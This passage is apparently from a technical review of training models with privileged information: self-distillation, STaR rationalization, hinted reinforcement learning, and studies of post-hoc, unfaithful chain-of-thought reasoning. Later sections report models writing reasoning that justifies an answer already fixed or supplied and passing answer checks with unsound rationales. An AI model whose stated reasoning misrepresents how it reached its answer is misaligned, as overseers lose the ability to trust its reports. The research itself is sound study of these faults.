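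The students improved on held-out questions even though the demonstrations seem specific to individual questions, probably because a demonstration also contains information that applies to other questions. A correct tool call shows which tool this request needs, but it also shows how to write a tool call, which is just as useful for the next request. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) makes this distinction for worked solutions, which can change a teacher's notation, structure and stopping point even if they contain nothing about the current problem.

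Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. On chemistry, their method scored four points higher than fine-tuning for a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points higher for a 14-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with their method than with fine-tuning because it couldn't make good use of the demonstrations. Their method took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long.

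The methods differed more in how much the models forgot. Supervised fine-tuning substantially lowered the average score on six general benchmarks, while the self-distilled students showed no significant drop. When one model learned the three tasks in turn, fine-tuning on each new task quickly reduced its performance on the earlier ones, but self-distillation preserved it. This may be partly because the teacher isn't far from the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a fine-tuned student.

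Self-distillation also preserved a thinking model's reasoning. The medical demonstrations contained answers without reasoning, and fine-tuning on them cut the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. The self-distilled student reached 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens. Its teacher was the same thinking model, which still reasoned at length when its prompt contained a short answer.

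It is less clear how much of this comes from training on the student's own attempts. On tool use, students trained on a fixed set of the same teacher's responses did worse. Ye and colleagues also found that on-policy training caused less forgetting. After distilling a safety prompt, the on-policy student scored about four points higher on medical questions than the off-policy one. But their two methods differ in the direction of the KL as well as in which model writes the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varies these separately, using ordinary stronger teachers, and finds that forward KL works about equally well on either model's text, while reverse KL works better on the student's.

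### Absorbing facts

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried to teach a model about events that happened after its training data ended. They took Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, about 200,000 tokens in all, and generated questions such as which regions the Myanmar earthquake affected. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
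| --- | --- | --- |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |
| Further training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

The student could absorb the articles, even though they differ from question to question, because each question identifies the disaster and the facts about that disaster are the same in training and in use. A strict reading of Zhu and colleagues' distinction would have ruled this out. In the phone game, the opening text doesn't determine where the phone is. A mathematics problem determines its answer, but the answers a student memorizes in training don't help with new problems. "Shared or specific" is therefore shorthand for two conditions: what the student sees must determine the hidden information, and what it learned in training must still apply in use.

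### Side effects and missing behaviour

Student models can also pick up habits that make sense only for a model that sees the hidden text. Some students trained by Shenfeld and colleagues began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss mostly removed the habit, but the researchers call this a heuristic fix.

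*EDGE-OPD* (Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues, 2026) studied such side effects with a simple one-paragraph prompt telling a 4-billion-parameter model that it is "EdgeRunner AI". After ordinary OPSD, the model never gave that name when asked who it was, even though the prompt is the same for every input and so should be easy to absorb. Without the prompt, the model almost never produced the name in its own attempts, so the teacher had nothing to reward. Reverse KL had the same difficulty with the rarely read note in the drawer game.

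They solved this by keeping the paragraph in the student's prompt while the student wrote half of its attempts, then removing the paragraph when computing the student's loss. Every variant trained this way learned the name, giving it on 52–67% of direct questions at the best checkpoint.

To limit side effects, they also measured how much the paragraph changed the teacher's probability for each token:

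$$e_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t, c) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t)$$

and trained only on tokens with a positive value. This was enough to teach the name. Training only on tokens with negative values, or only on those with values near zero, never taught it. But the filter wasn't necessary, since students trained on every token learned the name at least as well and did no worse on a mathematics contest, AIME 2025. These were mostly single training runs on one model, so the experiment is better evidence about why the name was missing than about how to prevent side effects.

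The filter did harm when the teacher's prompt contained a worked solution instead. Contest accuracy started at 53% and did not exceed 39% at any later checkpoint. The tokens that the worked solution made more likely were often the ones that revealed the answer or committed to it too early.

Where side effects appear may depend on how similar the tasks are. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) builds a small mathematical model in which the overlap between the model's internal representations of new and old inputs controls how much training on one changes behaviour on the other.

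### Rules mixed with facts about a user

Real prompts often combine both kinds of information. Suppose a travel agency's prompt contains rules (quote prices in euros, confirm before booking) and a customer profile (vegetarian, flies from Lisbon). If the model will only serve this customer, the whole prompt is constant and the student can in principle absorb all of it. But the training questions have to include some where each item changes the teacher's answer. If no question concerns food, the teacher answers almost identically with or without the word "vegetarian", and the student can't learn that the customer is vegetarian.

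A student that serves many customers and can't tell them apart can absorb the rules, but it learns only an average of the customers' profiles. If one customer in ten is vegetarian, a student trained on forward KL would recommend vegetarian restaurants in about one conversation in ten, regardless of who was asking. It might also add "since you're vegetarian", because its teacher did.

A customer number in the student's prompt could fix this for customers who were in the training data. Snell and colleagues tried something similar with four classification tasks, where the teacher saw a task's instructions and the student saw only a number standing for them. They then reassigned the numbers and trained again. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the student relied on the text and largely ignored the number. Its accuracy at a task was 68% with the right number and 61% with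 a wrong one. When they paired every number with every kind of text, accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one, so the student was using the number. By analogy, if an agency's Lisbon customers mostly ask about Lisbon flights, its model might associate their profiles with that topic instead of their numbers. The model also couldn't link a new customer's number to a profile, because that number wasn't in the training data.

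A safer design is to distil only the rules and leave the profile in both prompts. The hidden information is then the same for everyone. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) proposes a related separation for mathematics, giving the teacher reusable relations instead of a complete solution. The agency should train with many different profiles, so the student learns to read them instead of memorizing one. The student can then absorb even rules that depend on the profile, such as free changes for gold members, because the profile is still in its prompt.

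## How does showing a model the answer produce training rationales?

Many datasets contain questions and answers but no reasoning. A model can write the missing reasoning itself, and when it gets a question wrong, it can try again with the answer in its prompt. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method based on this idea, called the Self-Taught Reasoner. It used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by today's standards, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. But reinforcement learning also has the problem that a model learns nothing from questions it never gets right, and the more recent solutions resemble STaR's.

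### The STaR loop

A rationale is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. STaR starts with a set of questions and answers, plus about ten worked examples that include rationales.

1. With the worked examples in its prompt, the model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. The model retries each question it got wrong, this time with the correct answer marked in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. The program again keeps only the attempts that end in the right answer.
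4. The program deletes the hint, leaving the question, the rationale and the answer.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, and go back to step 1 with the new model. They stop when accuracy levels off.

One question in the paper asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are a mouth, a grocery cart, a super market, a fruit basket and a fruit market. Suppose the model reasons that shops sell grapes and picks "super market". The program discards this attempt and prompts the model again with "(CORRECT)" beside "grocery cart". The model now writes that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, so a grocery cart makes the most sense. The program accepts this rationale and deletes the mark from the prompt, and the model trains on the rationale as if it had written it without help. In the next round, the new model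 gets the question without the mark. If it answers correctly, its unaided rationale replaces the earlier one.

Without step 3, the model would never train on the grape question until it happened to get it right. Zelikman and colleagues describe the hint as a way to sample from a different distribution. Writing *x* for the question, *y* for the correct answer and *r* for a rationale, an unaided attempt samples from p(r | x), and a hinted attempt samples from p(r | x, y). By Bayes' rule,

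$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

If only one attempt in a thousand reaches the right answer, a rationale that always leads to it becomes a thousand times as likely. But a real model with a hint in its prompt only approximates this formula, and it can write a rationale that would not have led to the answer without the hint.

### What rationalization added

The first test was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the working written out digit by digit. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round with rationalization, it got 32% right. Without rationalization, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. Accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without working.

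The other tests were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the model's unaided rationales. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization added 3.7 points, which brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times its size. The gain was larger, from 60.9% to 69.9%, when the researchers left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning data. On GSM8K, rationalization made almost no difference because it supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems (about 37).

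### What the answer check misses

The program checks only the final answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest. With five options per question, it guesses right 14 times, so about a third of the rationales that pass the check are unsound. With two options, it guesses right 35 times, and more than half are unsound. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that tasks where guesses are often right produce many poor rationales, and leave filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

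The check is even weaker after a hint, because the model can pass it by copying the marked option. In the five-option example, the model would retry its 56 failures. In the worst case, it would give unsound reasoning for the marked option every time, and 70% of the training rationales would be unsound. Addition is safer because a mistake in the written working usually leads to a wrong total, although the check is less reliable when the prompt contains the correct total.

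Some of GPT-J's rationales for correct answers were circular. They gave a property that the answer must have, asserted that the chosen option had it, and concluded that the option was correct. Crowdworkers tended to prefer the trained model's rationales to the untrained model's, but a rationale can be convincing without being the reason for the answer. Newer models have a similar weakness. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models that see the answer tend to state it early and then write reasoning that leads to it.

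Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts, as an alternative to showing the model the answer, produced more right answers from wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless.

### Hints in reinforcement learning

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, needs both right and wrong attempts at a problem. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, the chance of getting both is

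$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is over 99% when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.8% when *p* is 0.001. Such low success rates are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in one training set.

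Several methods from 2025 and 2026 raise *p* by adding a hint or part of a solution to the prompt. The model still has to finish the problem, and the prompt usually doesn't contain the final answer, so the answer check is more informative than it is after rationalization. (In OPSD, by contrast, only the teacher sees the solution.)

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) first showed the model half of a written solution, then a quarter. A final stage with no hints brought no further gain. In tests without hints, their 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 61.8% to 72.5% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and from 49.5% to 62.3% on the 2025 one. The number of problems it failed in all 32 attempts fell from five to two on the 2024 contest and from six to three on the 2025 one. These results are compared with the model before training, so they don't isolate the effect of the hints.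 But in a separate comparison, training on hard problems without hints was much slower.

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives hints only when all of the model's attempts at a problem have failed. The first hints name a relevant concept, later ones outline a plan, and the last ones give calculation steps. Once an attempt succeeds, the method stops giving hints and replaces one of the failed attempts with the successful one. It gives no hints in the first 15% of training, and after that it drops each hint once the model can solve the problem alone. Giving hints from the start lowered the final score by 9%, which the researchers attribute to dependence on hints.

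Without hints at test time, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Scaf-GRPO averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 45.2% after plain GRPO. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, from 30.0% to 43.3%, which is four more problems out of 30. The advantage may depend on the model and data. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scaf-GRPO did no better than plain GRPO on two other models (41.0% vs. 41.1%, and 21.5% vs. 21.9%).

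Qu and colleagues' method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), uses the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the model succeed at least once. The opening never gets shorter during training. Instead, half of the training prompts for hard problems contain it and half don't, so the model practises both with and without help. They tested this on 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. All the scores below are without help, and HMMT is a contest that is usually harder than the AIME:

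| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Plain GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Plain GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |
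| Fine-tuning on the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |

The model trained on the hard problems, so only the contest columns measure performance on new ones. Help mattered most when training also included easy problems, because plain GRPO then improved mainly on those and made little progress on the hard ones. Fine-tuning on the same human solutions made the model worse at both contests than it was before training. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between human solutions and the model's own reasoning.

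A model can also write its own hints. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the model turn a reference solution into a plan, and show it the plan only when all its unaided attempts have failed. This raised average unaided scores by 1.2 to 2.0 points over plain GRPO on three models. Plans from the current model worked better than plans from its initial version or from a stronger model. Other variants adjust how much of the solution to reveal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the amount to aim for a target success rate, while *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals another fraction after each failure and keeps a hinted attempt only if it beats all the unaided ones.

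### From hinted to unaided success

STaR deletes the hint before training, but QuestA, Scaf-GRPO and POPE leave it in the prompt when they update the model on a hinted attempt. The last three therefore make the model better at solving problems with hints, and rely on that improvement carrying over to problems without them.

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where training on hinted prompts would leave a model unable to solve the problem unaided. Suppose the model can choose between a shortcut that always works with the hint and never without it, and a robust method that works 30% of the time either way. Training on hinted prompts favours the shortcut because it succeeds more often when the hint is present.

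An experiment by Qu and colleagues gives some evidence about why hinted training carries over to problems without hints. They told the model to continue from the partial solution without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. The model then did better when it had the partial solution but worse when it didn't. They explain that when a model goes back over the given steps, it also practises from points that it could plausibly reach alone.

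Agrawal and colleagues found that deleting the hint before the update made training collapse, because it gives the unaided model too much credit for successes that depended on the hint. STaR also deletes its hints, but it uses supervised fine-tuning and starts again from the original model each round, which probably limits the damage.

Agrawal and colleagues correct for the hint by weighting each hinted attempt by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. If the model succeeds 1% of the time unaided and 50% of the time with the hint, successes get an average weight of 0.02 and failures 1.98. In theory, the average update is then the same as it would be without hints, but a batch is much more likely to contain a success. In practice, they apply the weights token by token and cap them, so the average updates match only approximately.

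They compared this method with plain GRPO and their own versions of three earlier hint methods, including POPE. With a 7-billion-parameter model, all three earlier methods beat plain GRPO on average. With 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, two of the three fell below it, though one of these differences was only 0.1 points. The weighted method had the best average at every size, beating plain GRPO by 3.9, 1.7 and 1.8 points. The results for the two smaller models come from single runs. However, after training with the weighted method, the 3-billion-parameter model solved only 1.3% of its hard training problems per attempt, compared with 6.1% after POPE.

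Another approach is to choose hints that the model depends on less. Xia and colleagues define "hint reliance" as the logarithm of an attempt's probability with the hint minus the logarithm of its probability without it. If ρ is the average reliance of the successful attempts, and *p<sub>h</sub>* and *p* are the success rates with and without the hint, then

$$p \ge p_h\,e^{-\rho}.$$

For example, if a hint raises the success rate to 50% with a reliance of 2, the unaided success rate must be at least 6.8%. The hint "Try factoring the left-hand side" should produce lower reliance than one that supplies the factors, because the model might have tried factoring without the hint.

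Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints, and reward it when the hints lead to both successes and failures and reliance stays low. In training, they divide reliance by the length of the attempt, so the guarantee above no longer applies. Still, rewarding low reliance raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average unaided score on mathematics from 42.7% to 44.2%, compared with 41.1% for plain GRPO. The hints also became shorter and more conceptual. Each training step took about 2.6 times as long as with plain GRPO.

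## Do rationales written from a known answer teach reasoning or justification?

A rationale written from a known answer can be a sound derivation, but models that see the answer often justify it instead of deriving it. Training on these justifications can make a student much worse at mathematics. It is less clear whether the student also starts choosing its answers first and justifying them afterwards, because few experiments have tested this directly.

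### Three different faults

A post-hoc rationale is reasoning that justifies an already fixed answer but did not produce it. The natural test of whether reasoning produced an answer is to delete or change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Suppose a model is told that 15% of 80 is 12 and has to show the working. It writes that 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, which makes 12. Every step is right, but the answer came from the prompt, not the working. A different fault is using facts the writer could not have had. In the phone game, a student's first line might be "The phone is in desk 1, so I'll go there". This may be true, but nothing the student has seen supports it. A third fault is a plain mistake in the reasoning. A model that takes 5% of 80 to be 5 and answers 13 is wrong, but its working shows how it reached the answer.

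In practice, these faults often occur separately. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled over 1,000 pieces of model reasoning as faithful or unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong ones. They attributed about 42% of the unfaithful cases to post-hoc reasoning and nearly all the rest to broken or irrelevant chains. But the experts could judge only from the text, and reasoning can look sound without having produced the answer.

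### Reverse chain-of-thought generation

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied giving a model a question and a finished answer and asking it for the reasoning in between. Most of the answers were full written responses to users' requests rather than single numbers.

The researchers measure "anchoring", or how strongly the reasoning depends on the answer, in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning, ignoring words already in the question and giving rare words more weight. The other two measures use a model's probabilities. In the formulas, *x*, *y* and *r* are again the question, answer and reasoning, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in uncertainty when the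 model can see the answer:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_t \Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Probabilistic anchoring is the fraction of the answer's unpredictability that the reasoning removes. With ℓ for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(y \mid x, r) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)},$$

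limited to values between 0 and 1. If the answer costs 2 bits per token given the question alone and 1.2 bits once the reasoning is added, the score is 0.4. A high score isn't necessarily bad. A complete solution to an algebra problem should make its answer nearly certain, so this measure is more informative for open-ended responses than for mathematics.

One possible remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. On requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, a forceful version of this instruction lowered lexical anchoring by 3% but raised trajectory anchoring by 11%. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the change in uncertainty, not its cause.

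Their own remedy has the model write a skeleton first. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out results ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then expands the skeleton into full reasoning. It can see the answer at both stages, but all three anchoring scores fell by 22–30%. In a further version, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher to write skeletons reliably and trained the student to produce them too.

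They then fine-tuned students on reasoning for 100,000 requests, written by a 235-billion-parameter model. These are the scores for a student with 8 billion parameters:

| Training reasoning | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Answer visible, no special instruction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
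| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told more forcefully | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The fall from 70.0 to 33.3 on the AIME doesn't measure the effect of showing the teacher the answer, because the training requests contained nothing like competition mathematics and the comparison has no student trained on reasoning written without the answer. A smaller experiment on ArenaHard did include such a student, which scored 45.2, compared with 44.0 for the student whose teacher saw the answer. The skeleton's advantage is more convincing because the students being compared trained on the same requests and answers. With a 32-billion-parameter student, however, the plain skeleton and ordinary reasoning written with the answer visible both scored 56.7 on the AIME.

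### Finding post-hoc reasoning in a model

Anchoring is a property of training text. To find out whether a trained model reasons post hoc, researchers have to check whether it already has an answer before it generates its reasoning.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five models of up to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes/no question. They recorded each model's internal activations just after the words "Let's think step by step:", before it had written any reasoning. They averaged the activations separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a simple probe scores new activations by how closely they point along it. On most tasks, a randomly chosen "yes" run scored higher than a randomly chosen "no" run over 90% of the time. On logical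 deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most, the figure was only 69–88%.

To test whether the readable answer affects what the model writes next, Cox and colleagues also added the direction to the activations while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding an equally large random direction. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible changed its answer and wrote that he is a basketball player. Other models kept their true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so some reversals may not have involved an earlier decision. The method also had little success in changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*,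 reversed reasoning models' decisions about whether to call a tool in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

Probes placed in the middle of the reasoning are harder to interpret. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on the moment just before a model names a wrong candidate. On a synthetic puzzle, the probes recovered the upcoming candidate 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore only be detecting the next word. In another model and task, the final answer was easier to recover than the candidate. This is less of a problem for probes read before the reasoning starts, because the answer isn't the next word there. On the synthetic puzzle, a probe at that point performed no better than chance,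 as expected if the model had to work the answer out.

Researchers can also study this question by putting a hint in the prompt, which places the model in a position much like that of a teacher that has been shown the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option, and looked for cases where the hint changed the answer but the reasoning never mentioned the hint. A probe applied before the reasoning predicted these cases about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of the reasoning, and a probe applied afterwards did better.

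Researchers can also catch post-hoc reasoning without looking inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said that India's Ajay River is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, now arguing that the comparison is meaningless for places on different continents.

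Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, compared with two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. They acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, so the reasoning could be causing the contradictory answers. They consider this less likely, partly because probes found some of the bias before the reasoning began.

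### Do students inherit the fault?

The most direct test is in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. Qwen3-8B, a thinking model, wrote one set of solutions to 935 mathematics problems seeing only the problems, and another set seeing the answers too, which its reasoning had to reach. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without the answers scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, and 71.7% on AIME problems. The copy trained on solutions written with the answers scored 78.9% on MATH-500 and 44.4% on AIME.

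The answer-conditioned solutions were shorter, but this didn't cause the loss, since a student trained on answer-blind solutions cut to matching lengths still scored 95.0%. The loss also appeared in programming, where the hidden answer was a reference solution, but not on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Across eight models, the loss ranged from 1 to 30 points and was larger for models with a stronger tendency to state the answer early when they could see it.

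Students picked up this habit too. On new problems with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on answer-conditioned solutions stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the rates were 45.2% and 35.8%. Part of the difference arises because the first student's reasoning is longer, so its first fifth contains more text. Counting within a fixed number of characters reduces the gap to two to four points.

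Stating an answer early is a sign of post-hoc reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the later text had no effect. A model might guess an answer, check it and then revise it. A stronger test would train students on each kind of solution, then check whether their answers change when their reasoning is deleted, or whether the answers can be read from their activations before the reasoning starts. None of these experiments did that. They give good evidence that students pick up bad habits and become less accurate, but only indirect evidence that their reasoning stops producing their answers.

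Studies of ordinary distillation offer a useful comparison, but their results are mixed. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for other models. So imitating reasoning doesn't by itself make a student's reasoning post hoc. But *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) found that distilled models rely more on memorized answers than models trained by reinforcement learning, and invent justifications for false answers planted in their memory.

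*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students' answers depend on the evidence they are given. A 4-billion-parameter model answered questions about scientific papers, and the researchers then edited the one fact that determined each answer. Before training, the model kept its original answer for 20.1% of the questions it had answered correctly before the edit. This rose to 29.6% after fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning and to 35.8% after on-policy distillation, even though accuracy on the unedited papers improved. When the teacher also saw which passage contained the evidence, the figure fell to 14.8%. The student's copy of the paper also contains that passage, so the student could imitate how this teacher used the evidence.

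There is less evidence on whether students learn to write as if they could see the teacher's hidden information. In Penaloza and colleagues' customer-service tests, the share of the student's attempts that mentioned this information did not rise during training. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that training a student to match a teacher that sees hidden information can cause this behavior and make long training runs unstable.

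### Why a backward rationale can still be worth learning

A student model trains only on the text of a rationale, so if a model told that the answer is 12 writes the same working as one that found it unaided, the two examples have the same effect. Mathematics textbooks are likewise full of proofs by people who already knew the result.

By the Bayes' rule formula for STaR's hints, a model that used a hint perfectly would write the same rationales, in the same proportions, as a model that worked without the answer and kept only its correct attempts. The 16-point loss on MATH-500 must therefore come from what real models do when asked to reach an answer they can see, not from conditioning on the answer itself.

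Changing the request supports this. When the same researchers left the answer visible but told the model to derive the solution from scratch and state the answer only at the end, the student's score rose from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%. These results seem to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that instructions to hide the answer don't help much. Telling the model to derive the solution may work better because it gives the model a task rather than only a prohibition, but the two experiments also used very different questions.

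Much of the damage also came from a small part of the text. Students trained only on solutions that stated the answer early scored 64.2%. Deleting the single line where the answer first appeared, about 1.4% of each solution, raised the score to 88.8%, so most of the remaining text was evidently usable.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that rationales that stated background knowledge improved a model's predictions even when they did not contain the answer. *RORA* (2024) describes the opposite extreme, vacuous rationales, which only combine the question and its answer into a statement.

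The value of a rationale written from a known answer depends on the alternative. A student trained on Qwen3-8B's unaided solutions scored 95.2%. Adding answer-hinted solutions to the problems Qwen3-8B had failed, as in STaR, lowered the score to 91.2%, so the extra problems did not make up for the worse reasoning. Knowing a good answer may help more with open-ended requests. In Peng and colleagues' smaller ArenaHard experiment, choosing the best of three answer-blind attempts gave a score of 46.7, while reasoning built from a skeleton gave 48.2, or 55.1 with the fine-tuned teacher.

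## Does a model reason better after learning from a copy of itself that reads the solution?

On-policy self-distillation often makes a model somewhat more accurate at mathematics, but little of the gain seems to come from showing the teacher the solution. In the setup that produced the first good results, the teacher also used a longer reasoning mode than the student, and students usually improve about as much when the teacher has that mode but not the solution.

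### The algorithm

In OPSD, a copy of the model is given the solution and scores the student's own attempt token by token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. Zhao and colleagues freeze the copy at the model's starting weights and stop each attempt after 1,024 tokens.

Write *x* for the problem, *c* for the solution, *y* for the attempt and *h<sub>t</sub>* for the problem plus the attempt's first *t* − 1 tokens. With *v* running over the vocabulary, the loss is

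$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid x)}\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v \min\!\left(\pi_T(v \mid h_t, c)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v \mid h_t, c)}{\pi_S(v \mid h_t)},\ \tau\right).$$

Without the cap τ, this is the forward KL averaged over positions. They added the cap because the teacher's and student's predictions differed most on stylistic tokens, such as the connecting words in an argument, and these tokens dominated training. They chose forward KL by experiment. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, forward KL raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 36.7% to 43.9% in 50 steps, while reverse KL reached 37.5%.

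They used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking switch. With thinking on, the model writes a long reasoning trace before its answer. With thinking off, it goes straight to a response, which may still show some steps. The weights are the same in both modes. Zhao and colleagues got the best results with thinking off for the student and on for the teacher. They then tested the students with thinking on, on three contests of 30 problems each (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025):

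| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on solutions | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the results of both methods. At step 100, OPSD beat GRPO's best checkpoint only for the smallest model. But OPSD uses far less compute, because it needs one short attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 50 steps of OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and GRPO took 114, with similar accuracy (38.0% and 37.1%).

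### Learning from feedback

Many tasks come without a reference solution, but a failed program usually produces an error message. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such feedback in a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The student makes several attempts at a question. If one succeeds, the teacher's prompt includes it as a correct solution. Otherwise the prompt includes the error output from the failed attempt. The teacher then rescores the original attempt, and each possible token *v* gets the weight

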